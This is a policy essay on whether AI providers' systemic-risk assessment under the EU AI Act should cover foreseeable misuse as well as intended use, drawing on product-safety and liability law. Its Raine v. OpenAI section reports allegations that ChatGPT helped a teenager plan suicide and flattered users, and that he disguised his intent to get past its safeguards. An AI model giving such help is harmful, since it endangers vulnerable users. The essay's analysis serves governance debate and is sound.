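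This problem is especially clear in ACT's comments on forecasting. ACT wanted providers to forecast only risks that are foreseeable and related to intended uses. But forecasting is one way a provider finds out which risks are foreseeable, so it can't know before it starts which ones meet that condition. ACT's request to delete open-ended red teaming would have removed another way.

Judging providers by what a competent expert would anticipate solves part of the problem, because a company cannot benefit from failing to investigate. But experts' knowledge also depends on testing, and hardly anyone except the provider can test a model before release. If every provider tested only intended uses, experts would know less too.

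A provider can foresee some harms without testing the new model, by learning from earlier models, published research and incident reports. It needs no experiment to realise that fraudsters will try to use a fluent writing tool. The circularity matters most for new abilities, which have no track record.

### Where inquiry could stop

Providers can reasonably reply that a duty to look everywhere has no natural end. A tester can always try another question, language or tool, and failing to find a harm does not prove that none exists. The novice trial took eight weeks and a whole laboratory to study one kind of harm with one generation of models, and still left wide uncertainty. No company could run such a trial for every conceivable harm. If a harm counts as foreseeable whenever one more test would have revealed it, a provider can never know that it has done enough.

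Thorough testing would have no natural end even if the inquiry were restricted to intended uses, because a general-purpose model may have thousands of them. The provider therefore needs a standard for when to stop testing, whatever the scope of the inquiry.

ACT suggested in its survey response that leading international risk-management standards and voluntary certifications, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), could be used to judge whether an evaluation was thorough enough. This approach is attractive because an auditor can check whether a company follows a standard. But general risk-management standards mainly describe a process, and a company can follow it carefully with a list of risks that is too short.

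Another possibility is to judge a provider by what other competent providers do. This standard is fairly definite and rises as practice improves. But if the rules cover only a handful of companies, those companies would be setting their own standard, and a test that all of them skipped would never be required.

A better rule would depend on how severe the harm could be and how much the next step of inquiry would cost. For each of the model's main abilities, the provider could ask a range of experts what serious harm that ability might contribute to and check the published evidence, since both cost little. If the possible harm is severe, the provider would run existing tests with a good harness. It would pay for something like the novice trial only if the harm could be catastrophic and the cheaper tests gave cause for concern. It could stop once a further step was unlikely to change its decision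 about release or safeguards.

In the example of the two risks, an inquiry that let the provider halve the chance of the epidemic would prevent five expected deaths a year, as many as eliminating the wrong doses would. That would justify a good deal of work on a risk that will probably never materialise. The virology case would also have passed each stage in 2025, because the possible harm was enormous, a suitable test existed, and o3 did well on it. Repeating the trial with current models could still be worthwhile, since the forecasters said that a large effect would more than double their estimate of the risk.

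A weakness of this rule is that it relies on experts to name possible harms first, and they may fail to think of one. The provider would also need some open-ended testing by outsiders, with time and money set aside in advance. This testing would end when the budget ran out, or earlier if several independent teams stopped finding new kinds of serious harm. The AI Office would have to say what budget is adequate, and it might set the figure too low or too high. But a provider that had done all this and still missed a harm would have a good case that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable.

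## Misuse in product-safety and liability law

Makers of lifts, toys and cleaning products also have to decide which uses to examine before selling them. Safety engineers concluded decades ago that examining the "intended use" is not enough, so they also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". EU lawmakers adopted the same pairing in the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, and courts use similar ideas when they decide who has to pay for an injury.

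### Intended use and predictable misuse

The pairing of intended use with reasonably foreseeable misuse comes from Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft safety standards. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces the definition from the guide's 1999 edition. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines intended use as use in accordance with the information that comes with a product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of use. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

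EU machinery law also covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, explains that a machine maker's risk analysis starts with the machine's stated purpose. Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, the maker must also consider how people can be expected to use the machine.

Household bleach shows why engineers count predictable misuse. An analysis limited to its intended use, cleaning and disinfecting, would cover burnt skin, fumes in a small bathroom and ruined clothes. It would give the manufacturer no reason to fit a child-resistant cap, which adults don't need for cleaning and which makes the bottle slightly more awkward to use. But small children drink from bottles they find in cupboards, and some adults mix bleach with acidic toilet cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. The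 manufacturer doesn't intend either misuse but can easily predict both and make them less likely at little cost.

Guide 51 mentions swallowing bleach as a misuse for which the instructions may describe first aid. However, it ranks information for users last among the ways of reducing risk, after safer design and protective devices, and does not allow such information to replace them, so a label warning people not to drink bleach cannot replace a better cap.

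A team that follows Guide 51 first identifies the likely users, then the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards, so misuse affects which hazards the team lists. The guide also cautions that a product with no history of accidents may still be risky, which is relevant to ACT's objection to "hypothetical" cases.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has almost the same definition in clause 3.15, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), includes the notes to the definition, under which the users can be lay or professional and the misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A nurse who knowingly skips a slow calibration step at the end of a long shift is misusing the device intentionally, but people who have worked on a ward could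 have predicted it.

ACT's formula includes intended use but omits reasonably foreseeable misuse. On the strict reading, under which a harm must arise during intended use, a bleach manufacturer could ignore the risk that a child drinks the bleach or that someone mixes it with toilet cleaner. The provider of one of the world's most capable AI models would then have to consider a narrower range of harms than a bleach manufacturer does now. The loose reading would include these accidents, because the chemical properties that make bleach useful also make it dangerous to drink or mix. But ACT did not say that it meant the loose reading, whereas standard-setters mention foreseeable misuse explicitly.

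### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Guide 51's definition does not mention other systems. The addition could cover, for example, software that ranks job applicants and receives applications that another AI system has tailored to its ranking criteria.

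European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, in four repeated steps:

- Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
- Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
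- Evaluate any other risks that show up in data collected after the system is on the market.
- Adopt measures to address the risks identified in the first step.

In the first step, the provider of the applicant-ranking software might find that the software favours men. In the second, it would consider the possibility that an employer uses the rankings to choose whom to dismiss. In the third, it might learn from customers' data that some employers use the rankings to set pay.

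The first step closely resembles ACT's formula, since it covers only foreseeable risks in intended use, and the fourth step refers back only to the first. ACT could have cited this as a precedent, but a provider cannot evaluate the risks of misuse in the second step without having identified them. A later paragraph of Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Recital 65* is clearer, describing a process in which the provider identifies risks in light of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also borrows Guide 51's phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". Recitals do not create duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

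The drafting history may explain the mismatch. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) analysed the Commission's 2021 draft, in which the first step covered the known and foreseeable risks of each high-risk system without mentioning its intended purpose. The French presidency of the Council proposed adding the intended purpose to the first step and deleting the step on misuse, and the Czech presidency agreed. The final law includes the addition, but lawmakers did not adopt the deletion, so foreseeable misuse remains in Article 9. The narrow wording of the first step may therefore be left over from a draft that had no separate step for misuse.

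Schuett read the draft as excluding risks from unforeseeable misuse. This makes providers responsible only for risks they can control and gives them more certainty about what the law requires. But if data from the market show that people are misusing the system in a way the provider had not foreseen, the provider must evaluate the resulting risks. Schuett also suggested that providers should put more effort into foreseeing risks with greater potential impact, so that it would be extremely difficult to claim credibly that a catastrophic risk was unforeseeable.

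The argument from control justifies leaving out unforeseeable misuse, because nobody can prepare for what they cannot anticipate, but it does not justify leaving out foreseeable misuse. A bleach manufacturer can fit a child-resistant cap even though it cannot control what children do. Article 9 of the final AI Act also deals with control separately, by covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Recital 65 goes further in the provider's favour. It states that dealing with foreseeable misuse should not require additional training of the system, although it encourages providers to consider such training. A provider may therefore have to examine a misuse without having to adopt every possible remedy, which partly answers the complaint about cost.

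None of this applies directly to the rules for identifying systemic risks, because the Act bases those rules on capabilities. But ACT's limit would not fit even the part of the Act that relies most on intended purpose.

### Whether malicious use is foreseeable behaviour

Fraud, theft and sabotage are predictable because some people will certainly attempt them. Article 3(13) requires the human behaviour to be reasonably foreseeable, but not lawful or well-meant. Read literally, it covers an employer who deliberately uses ranking software to exclude applicants of a certain religion, and a fraudster who uses the same software to find people desperate for work.

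Safety engineers often define foreseeable misuse more narrowly. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), by a working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to behaviour that is lawful and in good faith, even if the user knows that it goes against the instructions. The working group called knowingly unlawful use "abuse" and thought that manufacturers generally need not consider it, except in some areas such as security. Medical engineers have a similar category, "abnormal use". The Johner Institute's examples of it include sabotage, gross negligence, and a hospital technician who switches off a ventilator's alarms because they are distracting. The last example fits the category poorly, because a technician silencing a distracting alarm seems quite predictable.

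The CEN and CENELEC paper is not binding and offers no formal definitions. Its exclusion makes sense for a kitchen knife because the manufacturer cannot make one that cuts meat but not people, a violent person can easily find another weapon, and one knife can injure only a limited number of people. A company that offers an AI model online, however, can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, and a single user could do far more harm.

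Cybersecurity specialists have long planned for malicious users. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) adapts cybersecurity methods in its recommendations for a voluntary framework by NIST, the US standards agency. The paper defines a "misuse case" as a way an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, maliciously or by accident. An adversary may be an outside attacker or an ordinary customer who uses the system to do harm.

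Barrett and colleagues advised developers to start by looking for useful applications they had not planned, such as by brainstorming or studying what competitors' customers do. A system with a harmless intended use may be much riskier if people start using it for something more sensitive. The developer then looks for misuse cases with red teaming and threat modelling, a systematic search for who might attack and how. It repeats the search at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and adds the results to its risk assessment. A developer can do this without knowing every product that other companies will build on its system. OpenAI listed several categories of potential misuse when it announced GPT-2 in 2019, so at least one developer could identify potential misuse well before the AI Act.

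Barrett and colleagues also distinguished misuse that attacks the AI system from misuse that uses the system to attack others. The CEN and CENELEC exception for security covers a hacker who breaks into the applicant-ranking software. It less obviously covers a criminal who uses a language model to break into a hospital's network, since the model is working normally.

It is practical to consider malice and accidents together, partly because the same safeguard may prevent both. Barrett and colleagues gave the example of software that accepts only inputs meeting certain criteria, which stops both an attacker's harmful input and an honest user's mistake. Their definition is advice on what developers should examine, so it cannot settle what Article 3(13) means. But it does show that "misuse" can include malice, and the wider definition is more useful for a technology that criminals can use at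 scale.

### Foreseeable use in product liability

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, though they are free to depart from it. Under the Restatement, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. If bleach in an ordinary bottle poisons a child, for example, the family could argue that a child-resistant cap was a reasonable alternative. A similar test applies to instructions and warnings.

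The commentary to the Restatement limits liability to uses that a seller can reasonably be expected to foresee, so sellers need not guard against every conceivable abuse. But a use does not become unforeseeable just because the seller advised against it. Misuse may show that the product was not defective, that the defect did not cause the injury, or that the user should bear part of the loss. A warning that leaves much of the danger in place is usually not enough if the seller could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

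Negligence is a separate ground for a claim and depends on whether the company took reasonable care. A third party's crime often breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm, but not when the likelihood of such a crime is what made the company's conduct careless, as when a hotel gives a guest's room key to a stranger who then robs the guest.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must take the product's reasonably foreseeable use into account. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration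 or the foreseeable behaviour of children. Adding warnings does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

The preamble's wording does not obviously cover a poisoner or a hacker. But if a product is defective, a third party's contribution to the damage, such as exploiting a security flaw, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The victim's own fault can reduce the compensation or rule it out. In most cases the manufacturer also has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, even if the manufacturer was unaware of it.

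American and European law both treat some misuse as foreseeable, and neither lets a company define foreseeable use simply by writing instructions. Both are less clear about deliberate crime. A court would first have to decide whether making the crime easier meant that the product was defective or the company careless.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him practical help and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI then announced changes, including parental controls and alerts to parents if it determined that a teenager might be in distress (Carrier Management, 2025).

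OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, it attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It said that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the output as their only source of factual information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that the model had directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings.

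The family disputed this account and accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model the boy used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming him for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management reported.

Defendants commonly plead every defence that might apply, so the list does not prove that OpenAI believed nobody could have foreseen such conversations. OpenAI's other arguments suggest that it had foreseen them. Companies do not usually prohibit uses they have never thought of, and a model that referred a user to help 100 times was presumably prepared for the subject. OpenAI could still argue that it did not foresee how this user would get past the safeguards, but people had been getting around chatbots' restrictions for years, so the general possibility was easy to anticipate.

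Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and so counts as the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce the damages the company pays.

Many more families have since sued. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company on 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who do not yet know whether the law can hold the developer responsible. It is less clear how far the Raines' case has progressed.

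A woman has also sued OpenAI over a user's violence against others, alleging in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. This may be a good defence, but a provider can expect that some of its users will be planning violence.

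### From liability to risk identification

A court in a liability case decides who should pay for a harm that has already happened, whereas a provider identifying systemic risks decides which harms to examine beforehand. OpenAI could therefore win the Florida case even if it should have included violent users in its list of risks.

How blame is divided matters in court but not when a provider is listing risks. If a court finds a user 70% responsible for an injury, the company may have to pay only 30% of the damages, but the injury is just as bad and preventing it is just as valuable. A provider that left out every harm for which a user would share the blame would overlook most of the misuse it could prevent.

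Liability also gives a company too little reason to examine the largest risks. Suppose a company has €10 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model contributes to a disaster costing €1 trillion. The expected damage is €100 million a year. But even if a court held the company fully liable, it could pay only €10 billion, so its expected liability is at most €1 million a year. A company that considered only its own potential losses would spend a hundredth of what the risk might justify. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes the same gap in nuclear energy, where US law caps operators' liability without reducing the harm an accident would cause.

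Some harms may never lead to a claim. Under the EU directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. The public would not be able to claim compensation for an election distorted by mass manipulation, although manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. A provider therefore cannot rely on the lawsuits it is likely to face to identify systemic risks.

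Product law's focus on predictable behaviour does apply to AI models. Users may ignore a provider's acceptable use policy, just as they may ignore the label on a bleach bottle, and the provider knows this. If a policy bans a use, that is usually a reason to consider the use when identifying risks, because the provider has already thought of it and judged it harmful enough to forbid.

American negligence law also addresses the worry that companies might set their own standard by all skipping the same test. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse skipping a test by showing that its competitors skipped it too, if the test was cheap and the possible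 harm severe.

Nuclear energy is again the closest precedent for malicious use. A nuclear operator remains liable if its inadequate security allows a third party to cause harm. Kierans and colleagues infer that AI companies should keep responsibility for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. Nuclear liability rests on special laws for an unusually dangerous industry, so it doesn't show that AI companies already have the same responsibility under general law. But an operator subject to such a rule has to consider theft and sabotage before the plant opens, even though neither is an intended use of the plant.

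## The arguments for a narrow scope

Established law gives little support to a limit based on intended use, so the case for one rests mainly on practical arguments. The App Association (ACT) could give its reasons only briefly, because the survey form allowed 500 characters for most answers on systemic risk. Engineers, companies and civil-society groups made the same points more fully elsewhere, arguing that a model's possible uses are too numerous to assess, that a risk has no meaning without a context, that providers should not answer for other people's actions, and that speculation diverts effort from harms that already occur. None of them asked for the limit ACT proposed, and several wanted providers to look at more kinds of misuse.

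### Too many uses to assess

The argument about numbers runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone can list.
2. Assessing a use properly takes expert time, and every provider has a limited amount of it.
3. A provider that has to assess everything will assess most of it badly.
4. The provider should therefore assess only the uses it planned for, because it can list those.

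Arguments for a narrow scope start from the difficulty of assessing every possible use of an AI model, which hardly anyone disputes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the research, calls the range of possible uses "unusually broad" and lists this among the technical features that make the risks hard to manage. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, wrote in its *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024) that assessing all downstream uses and misuses is inherently difficult, and that documentation requirements should reflect the information that providers can reasonably get.

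ACT was mostly worried about small companies. It proposed duties tiered by risk and wanted outside evaluators to take over some of the work. When the survey asked how to measure the success of each step, ACT suggested judging risk identification by "minimal compliance/paperwork requirements" and support for small firms' use of AI, a standard by which a provider that listed no risks would do very well.

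Small companies rarely train models that fall under these rules. Training a model with 10^25 operations, the threshold for the systemic-risk rules, would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about €14 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for €2 an hour. That excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers. The burden on small firms is a reason to give them easier terms, not to let the largest AI companies ignore misuse.

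ACT could reply that the same experts expected the threshold to cover hundreds of models before long, and that small firms already pay indirectly when a provider passes on its costs. Both points are fair, though the indirect cost is probably low. A provider that spent €20 million on assessment and had 10 million paying customers could recover the money by charging each an extra €2.

A more basic objection is that providers do not have to list uses. Fraud, advertising and ghost-writing all draw on a model's ability to write fluently, so a provider can start from a few dozen abilities and ask what could go wrong with each. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide for industry and public authorities, lists 28 risks of models that generate text, images or video. Nine arise in proper use, seven from misuse, and twelve from attacks on the models. Adding misuse to proper use lengthens the list from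 9 to 16. The guide does not deal with systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, and someone else might divide the same dangers into 10 or 50, but its list is finite.

OpenAI tried something like this with Codex, its early model for writing software. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and four co-authors, describes how the team used an evaluation of the model's capabilities to inform its hazard analysis. The team assumed that people would use the model through a programming interface or an assistant such as GitHub Copilot, and did not need to know every program they might write with it. The method was still laborious because an expert had to interpret and classify the model's outputs.

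Defenders of a narrow scope can argue that even a short list can take a great deal of work to examine. The single entry "cyber offence" covers a great many targets, tools and techniques. The same is true of "writing software", which would appear on almost any list of intended uses. Whichever list a provider uses, it has to decide how thoroughly to examine each entry, and its limited resources matter most in that decision.

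### No risk without a context

A more philosophical argument is that risks outside the intended uses cannot be assessed at all:

1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on who uses it, for what, and with what safeguards.
2. Nobody can estimate the likelihood or severity of a harm without specifying those conditions.
3. Only the provider's intended uses specify them for a general-purpose model.
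4. A provider can therefore assess risks only in relation to intended uses.

The best technical support for this argument comes from Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf borrowed the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars. The University of York's guidance on autonomous vehicles, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, gives the standard definition of the term as the set of conditions for which engineers design a vehicle or one of its driving features. Evidence that a car drives safely on a motorway in clear weather is weak evidence that it will drive safely on city streets or in snow.

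General-purpose models have no defined domain of use, and Khlaaf concluded that the number of applications had made it "intractable" to evaluate their safety. Khlaaf proposed a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

The harm a model's error causes depends on how the model is used, as an example in the paper's template shows. Developers train an image classifier to detect skin cancer, but their data include too few people with darker skin, so the classifier is more likely to miss cancers in those patients. The template gives this hazard the second-highest grade for both severity and frequency. The same kind of mistake in a classifier that sorts holiday photographs would do almost no damage.

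The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. Language models can write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. But the email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model doesn't have access to. A model could therefore refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails. Disinformation poses the same problem, because even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context.

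Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, applied this reasoning to the Code's first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024). It feared that providers would handle well-evidenced risks with an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach". It thought persuasion and manipulation in particular were too dependent on context to evaluate meaningfully in the model alone.

An assessor needs a context of use, but it does not have to be one the provider intended. "A criminal group with moderate skills uses the model to attack a hospital that has not updated its software" specifies the user, the purpose and the safeguards at least as well as "an office worker drafts a letter". The Code's risk scenarios are descriptions of this kind.

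Even for cars, safety work extends beyond the design domain. Under the University of York guidance, the developer must also show that the vehicle detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver. A carmaker that had never considered what its car does when it starts to snow would fail this requirement. Defining the domain of a complex system in the real world is also "extremely challenging", according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center, who warn that the definition is often incomplete.

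A commenter on the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* made a related point about a metal rod in a car. A rod that meets a safety standard would be just as safe if the standard had never existed, although it would then be unwise to rely on it. Likewise, a model's ability to help an attacker does not depend on whether anyone has written down its operating conditions. Writing them down helps the provider measure the danger and convince others of the result.

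Khlaaf's method would save little work for a model with many intended uses. Assessors using it go through 17 fields of application, 8 kinds of people involved, 6 points of attack or contact, 19 protected characteristics such as age and religion, and 7 kinds of assets, and consider how they interact. These main entries alone produce 108,528 combinations (17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7), or 6,384 for a single field. An assessor could dismiss most of them quickly, but a provider that sold its model for use in all 17 fields would still have a lot of work to do, even if it left out criminal misuse.

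A provider may argue that its estimates of misuse will be rougher than its estimates of intended use, because customers tell it how they work and criminals don't. This is often true, so the provider should give its misuse estimates wider margins of error and perhaps consult people who investigate crime.

Khlaaf, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Hugging Face would probably all reject ACT's limit, although their arguments seem to support it. Khlaaf comes closest to accepting it by calling for an assessment of each intended use, but also criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what they intended. Khlaaf wrote that in safety engineering, safety has to include the harm that may come from the intent itself. Khlaaf's paper also treats security threats as a type of hazard, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that leaves out attackers.

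Narayanan and Kapoor wanted more research on misuse and less faith in training models to refuse. They thought testers should find out what new things a model lets an adversary do, such as automating a whole cyberattack from choosing the victim to hiding the traces, so that others have time to prepare defences. They saw no need to ask whether people can misuse a model, since "the answer is always yes". They wanted outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a danger it cannot fix has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, and would be better off not knowing. ACT, by contrast, had asked the Code's drafters to delete open-ended testing by outsiders.

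Hugging Face shared ACT's dislike of "remote and unlikely hazards", but the list it proposed instead included the "drastic" scaling up of abuse, such as hackers using a model to search terabytes of data for security flaws and leaked passwords. It also wanted tests that measure a model's performance in intended and hostile uses side by side.

Some people also think Narayanan and Kapoor overstated the role of context. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves made an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

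### Responsibility for other people's actions

It seems fair for people to answer for what they control. A provider controls its model, the firm that builds a product controls the interface and the customers it accepts, and a criminal controls the crime. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, and criminal law deals with offenders. On this argument, the provider should assess only what it can examine and change in the model, and leave the rest to others.

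Two submissions on drafts of the Code make this case. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed both and sent them to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025, according to the entry that lists them in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2024).

In the February submission, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft asked the drafters to limit evaluation and mitigation to what a provider can do "exclusively at the model layer". Providers would no longer have to evaluate a model for every present and future deployment relevant to a risk. Microsoft accepted that work on models and work on systems must fit together, but pointed out that the Act already regulates high-risk systems.

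The April submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, applied the same idea to the list of risks. Microsoft asked the drafters to limit the list to risks that a provider can assess at the model level. It also wanted harmful manipulation moved to an appendix of factors that providers would only be encouraged to consider. It argued that manipulation depends heavily on how a product is designed, and that the Act already bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques.

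The ban is a weak substitute for an assessment because it does not make anyone measure how persuasive a new model is before release, and the organisers of a covert propaganda campaign would ignore it. The rules on systems leave a similar gap, since a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system and a criminal who buys direct access to a model will not assess its risks. In both cases, if the provider does not assess the danger, probably nobody will.

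Cost matters as well as control when dividing up the work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the duty to prevent a harm falls on whoever can do so most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 firms build products on the same model. The provider could test the model's ability to find software flaws for €2 million. If each firm ran a simpler test for €50,000 instead, they would spend €50 million in total to learn roughly the same thing. But a hospital's supplier could more cheaply prevent a risk that arises from how that hospital organises its wards, because the supplier already knows how they are organised and the provider would have to find out.

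Microsoft had a reasonable point about manipulation. A companion app that remembers its users' secrets and sends them messages at night can influence them in ways that no test of the model alone would reveal. However, the boundary between model and system is blurred, because every test puts some software, called a harness, around the model. The ARC-AGI-3 scores showed that a better harness can transform a model's results. A provider that tested only the model would still have to choose a harness, and could make a dangerous ability look small by choosing a poor one.

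Microsoft's limit and ACT's would also conflict. The people who build and use products mostly decide how a model is used, so a provider that looks only at the model has to work from its capabilities. A test of whether the model can break into a computer network gives the same result whether the user is a security consultant or a thief. Microsoft did not ask in either submission to remove weapons, cyber offence or loss of control from the list.

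One of Microsoft's requests resembled an intended-use limit. Microsoft wanted providers to test for systemic risks only in the languages they claim to support, because good data and tests are scarce in many others. Ordinary customers would mostly be unaffected, but an attacker may choose an unsupported language if the model's safeguards work less well in it.

Providers might also fear that examining a danger will make them liable for it. A lawyer could quote a provider's own report to prove that it knew what criminals might do with the model. This could discourage frank reporting, and lawmakers might respond by restricting the use of such reports in court. Excluding the danger from the risks providers must identify would only give them more reason not to investigate it.

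### Speculative and demonstrated risks

One argument for a narrow scope is that a provider's duties should cover only risks for which there is evidence, because its experts have limited time. Some harms from AI are already well documented, while others may never occur. The more time experts spend on harms that may never occur, the less they have for the documented ones.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank, made this argument when the AI Office first consulted on the Code in 2024. It considered research into future risks essential but wanted providers' obligations to focus primarily on "known and observed risks". It also wanted the Code to state that its core purpose was to promote innovation and AI adoption.

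CDT Europe, the Brussels organisation linked to the Center for Democracy and Technology, also complained about speculation, but for nearly the opposite reason. It works on human rights and wanted the Code to protect them better. In its comments on the first draft, it objected that the list of risks put weapons and cyber offence at the top and discrimination last, even though researchers had found racial bias in models' medical answers and bias in hiring decisions. It expected providers to prioritise the risks the Code named and give little attention to any it left out.

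CDT Europe did not ask for an intended-use limit, and such a limit would have defeated several of its requests. It wanted the drafters to add child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the list, and described both as widely known results of misuse. It also asked them to include invasions of privacy and mass surveillance, and to define discrimination without confining it to illegal or large-scale cases. It accepted that providers should weigh a risk's severity as well as its likelihood, and wanted the list to remain open to additions.

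Events soon gave its concern some support. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary".

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "systemic". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society, and notes that the AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from models. Hugging Face's warning about careless commercial deployment is close to the first meaning. Its example was faulty AI-generated code causing a worldwide computer failure like the one at the security company CrowdStrike that had recently disrupted businesses. Such a failure could happen without any misuse. A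 provider could consistently include both this and a terrorist attack on its list.

Requiring observed harm has a serious weakness for rare, very large harms, because decades can pass without a case, as in the earlier example of the epidemic. A Code restricted to observed harms would also have covered less than the Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects.

Evidence can also appear quickly once researchers look for it. CDT Europe wrote in November 2024 that there was no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from biological weapons or cyberattacks. Within months, o3 had matched top virologists on a laboratory test, though the later trial with novices found no significant benefit. CDT Europe may have been right about the size of the danger at the time, but the evidence for that comes from researchers who studied a risk it had called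 theoretical.

Supporters of the argument can accept this and still object to the share of money and staff that goes to catastrophic risks. A company's twentieth specialist in biological weapons may well prevent less harm than its first specialist in discrimination would. That is a good reason for a provider to spread its effort more evenly, which it can do while keeping both risks on its list. Anyone who wants rules based on evidence should also want more evidence to be collected. In its April submission, Microsoft asked to remove reporting on "near-misses", events that almost led to serious harm, although they are one of the sources of evidence that are easiest to collect.

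### Other ways to shorten the list

These arguments support several possible filters, which people easily confuse with an intended-use limit because they all reduce a provider's work. SIIA proposed considering "marginal risk", the difference between the risk from a model and the risk from the next best alternative. If a search engine already gives a burglar the same advice about locks, a chatbot that repeats it adds very little risk.

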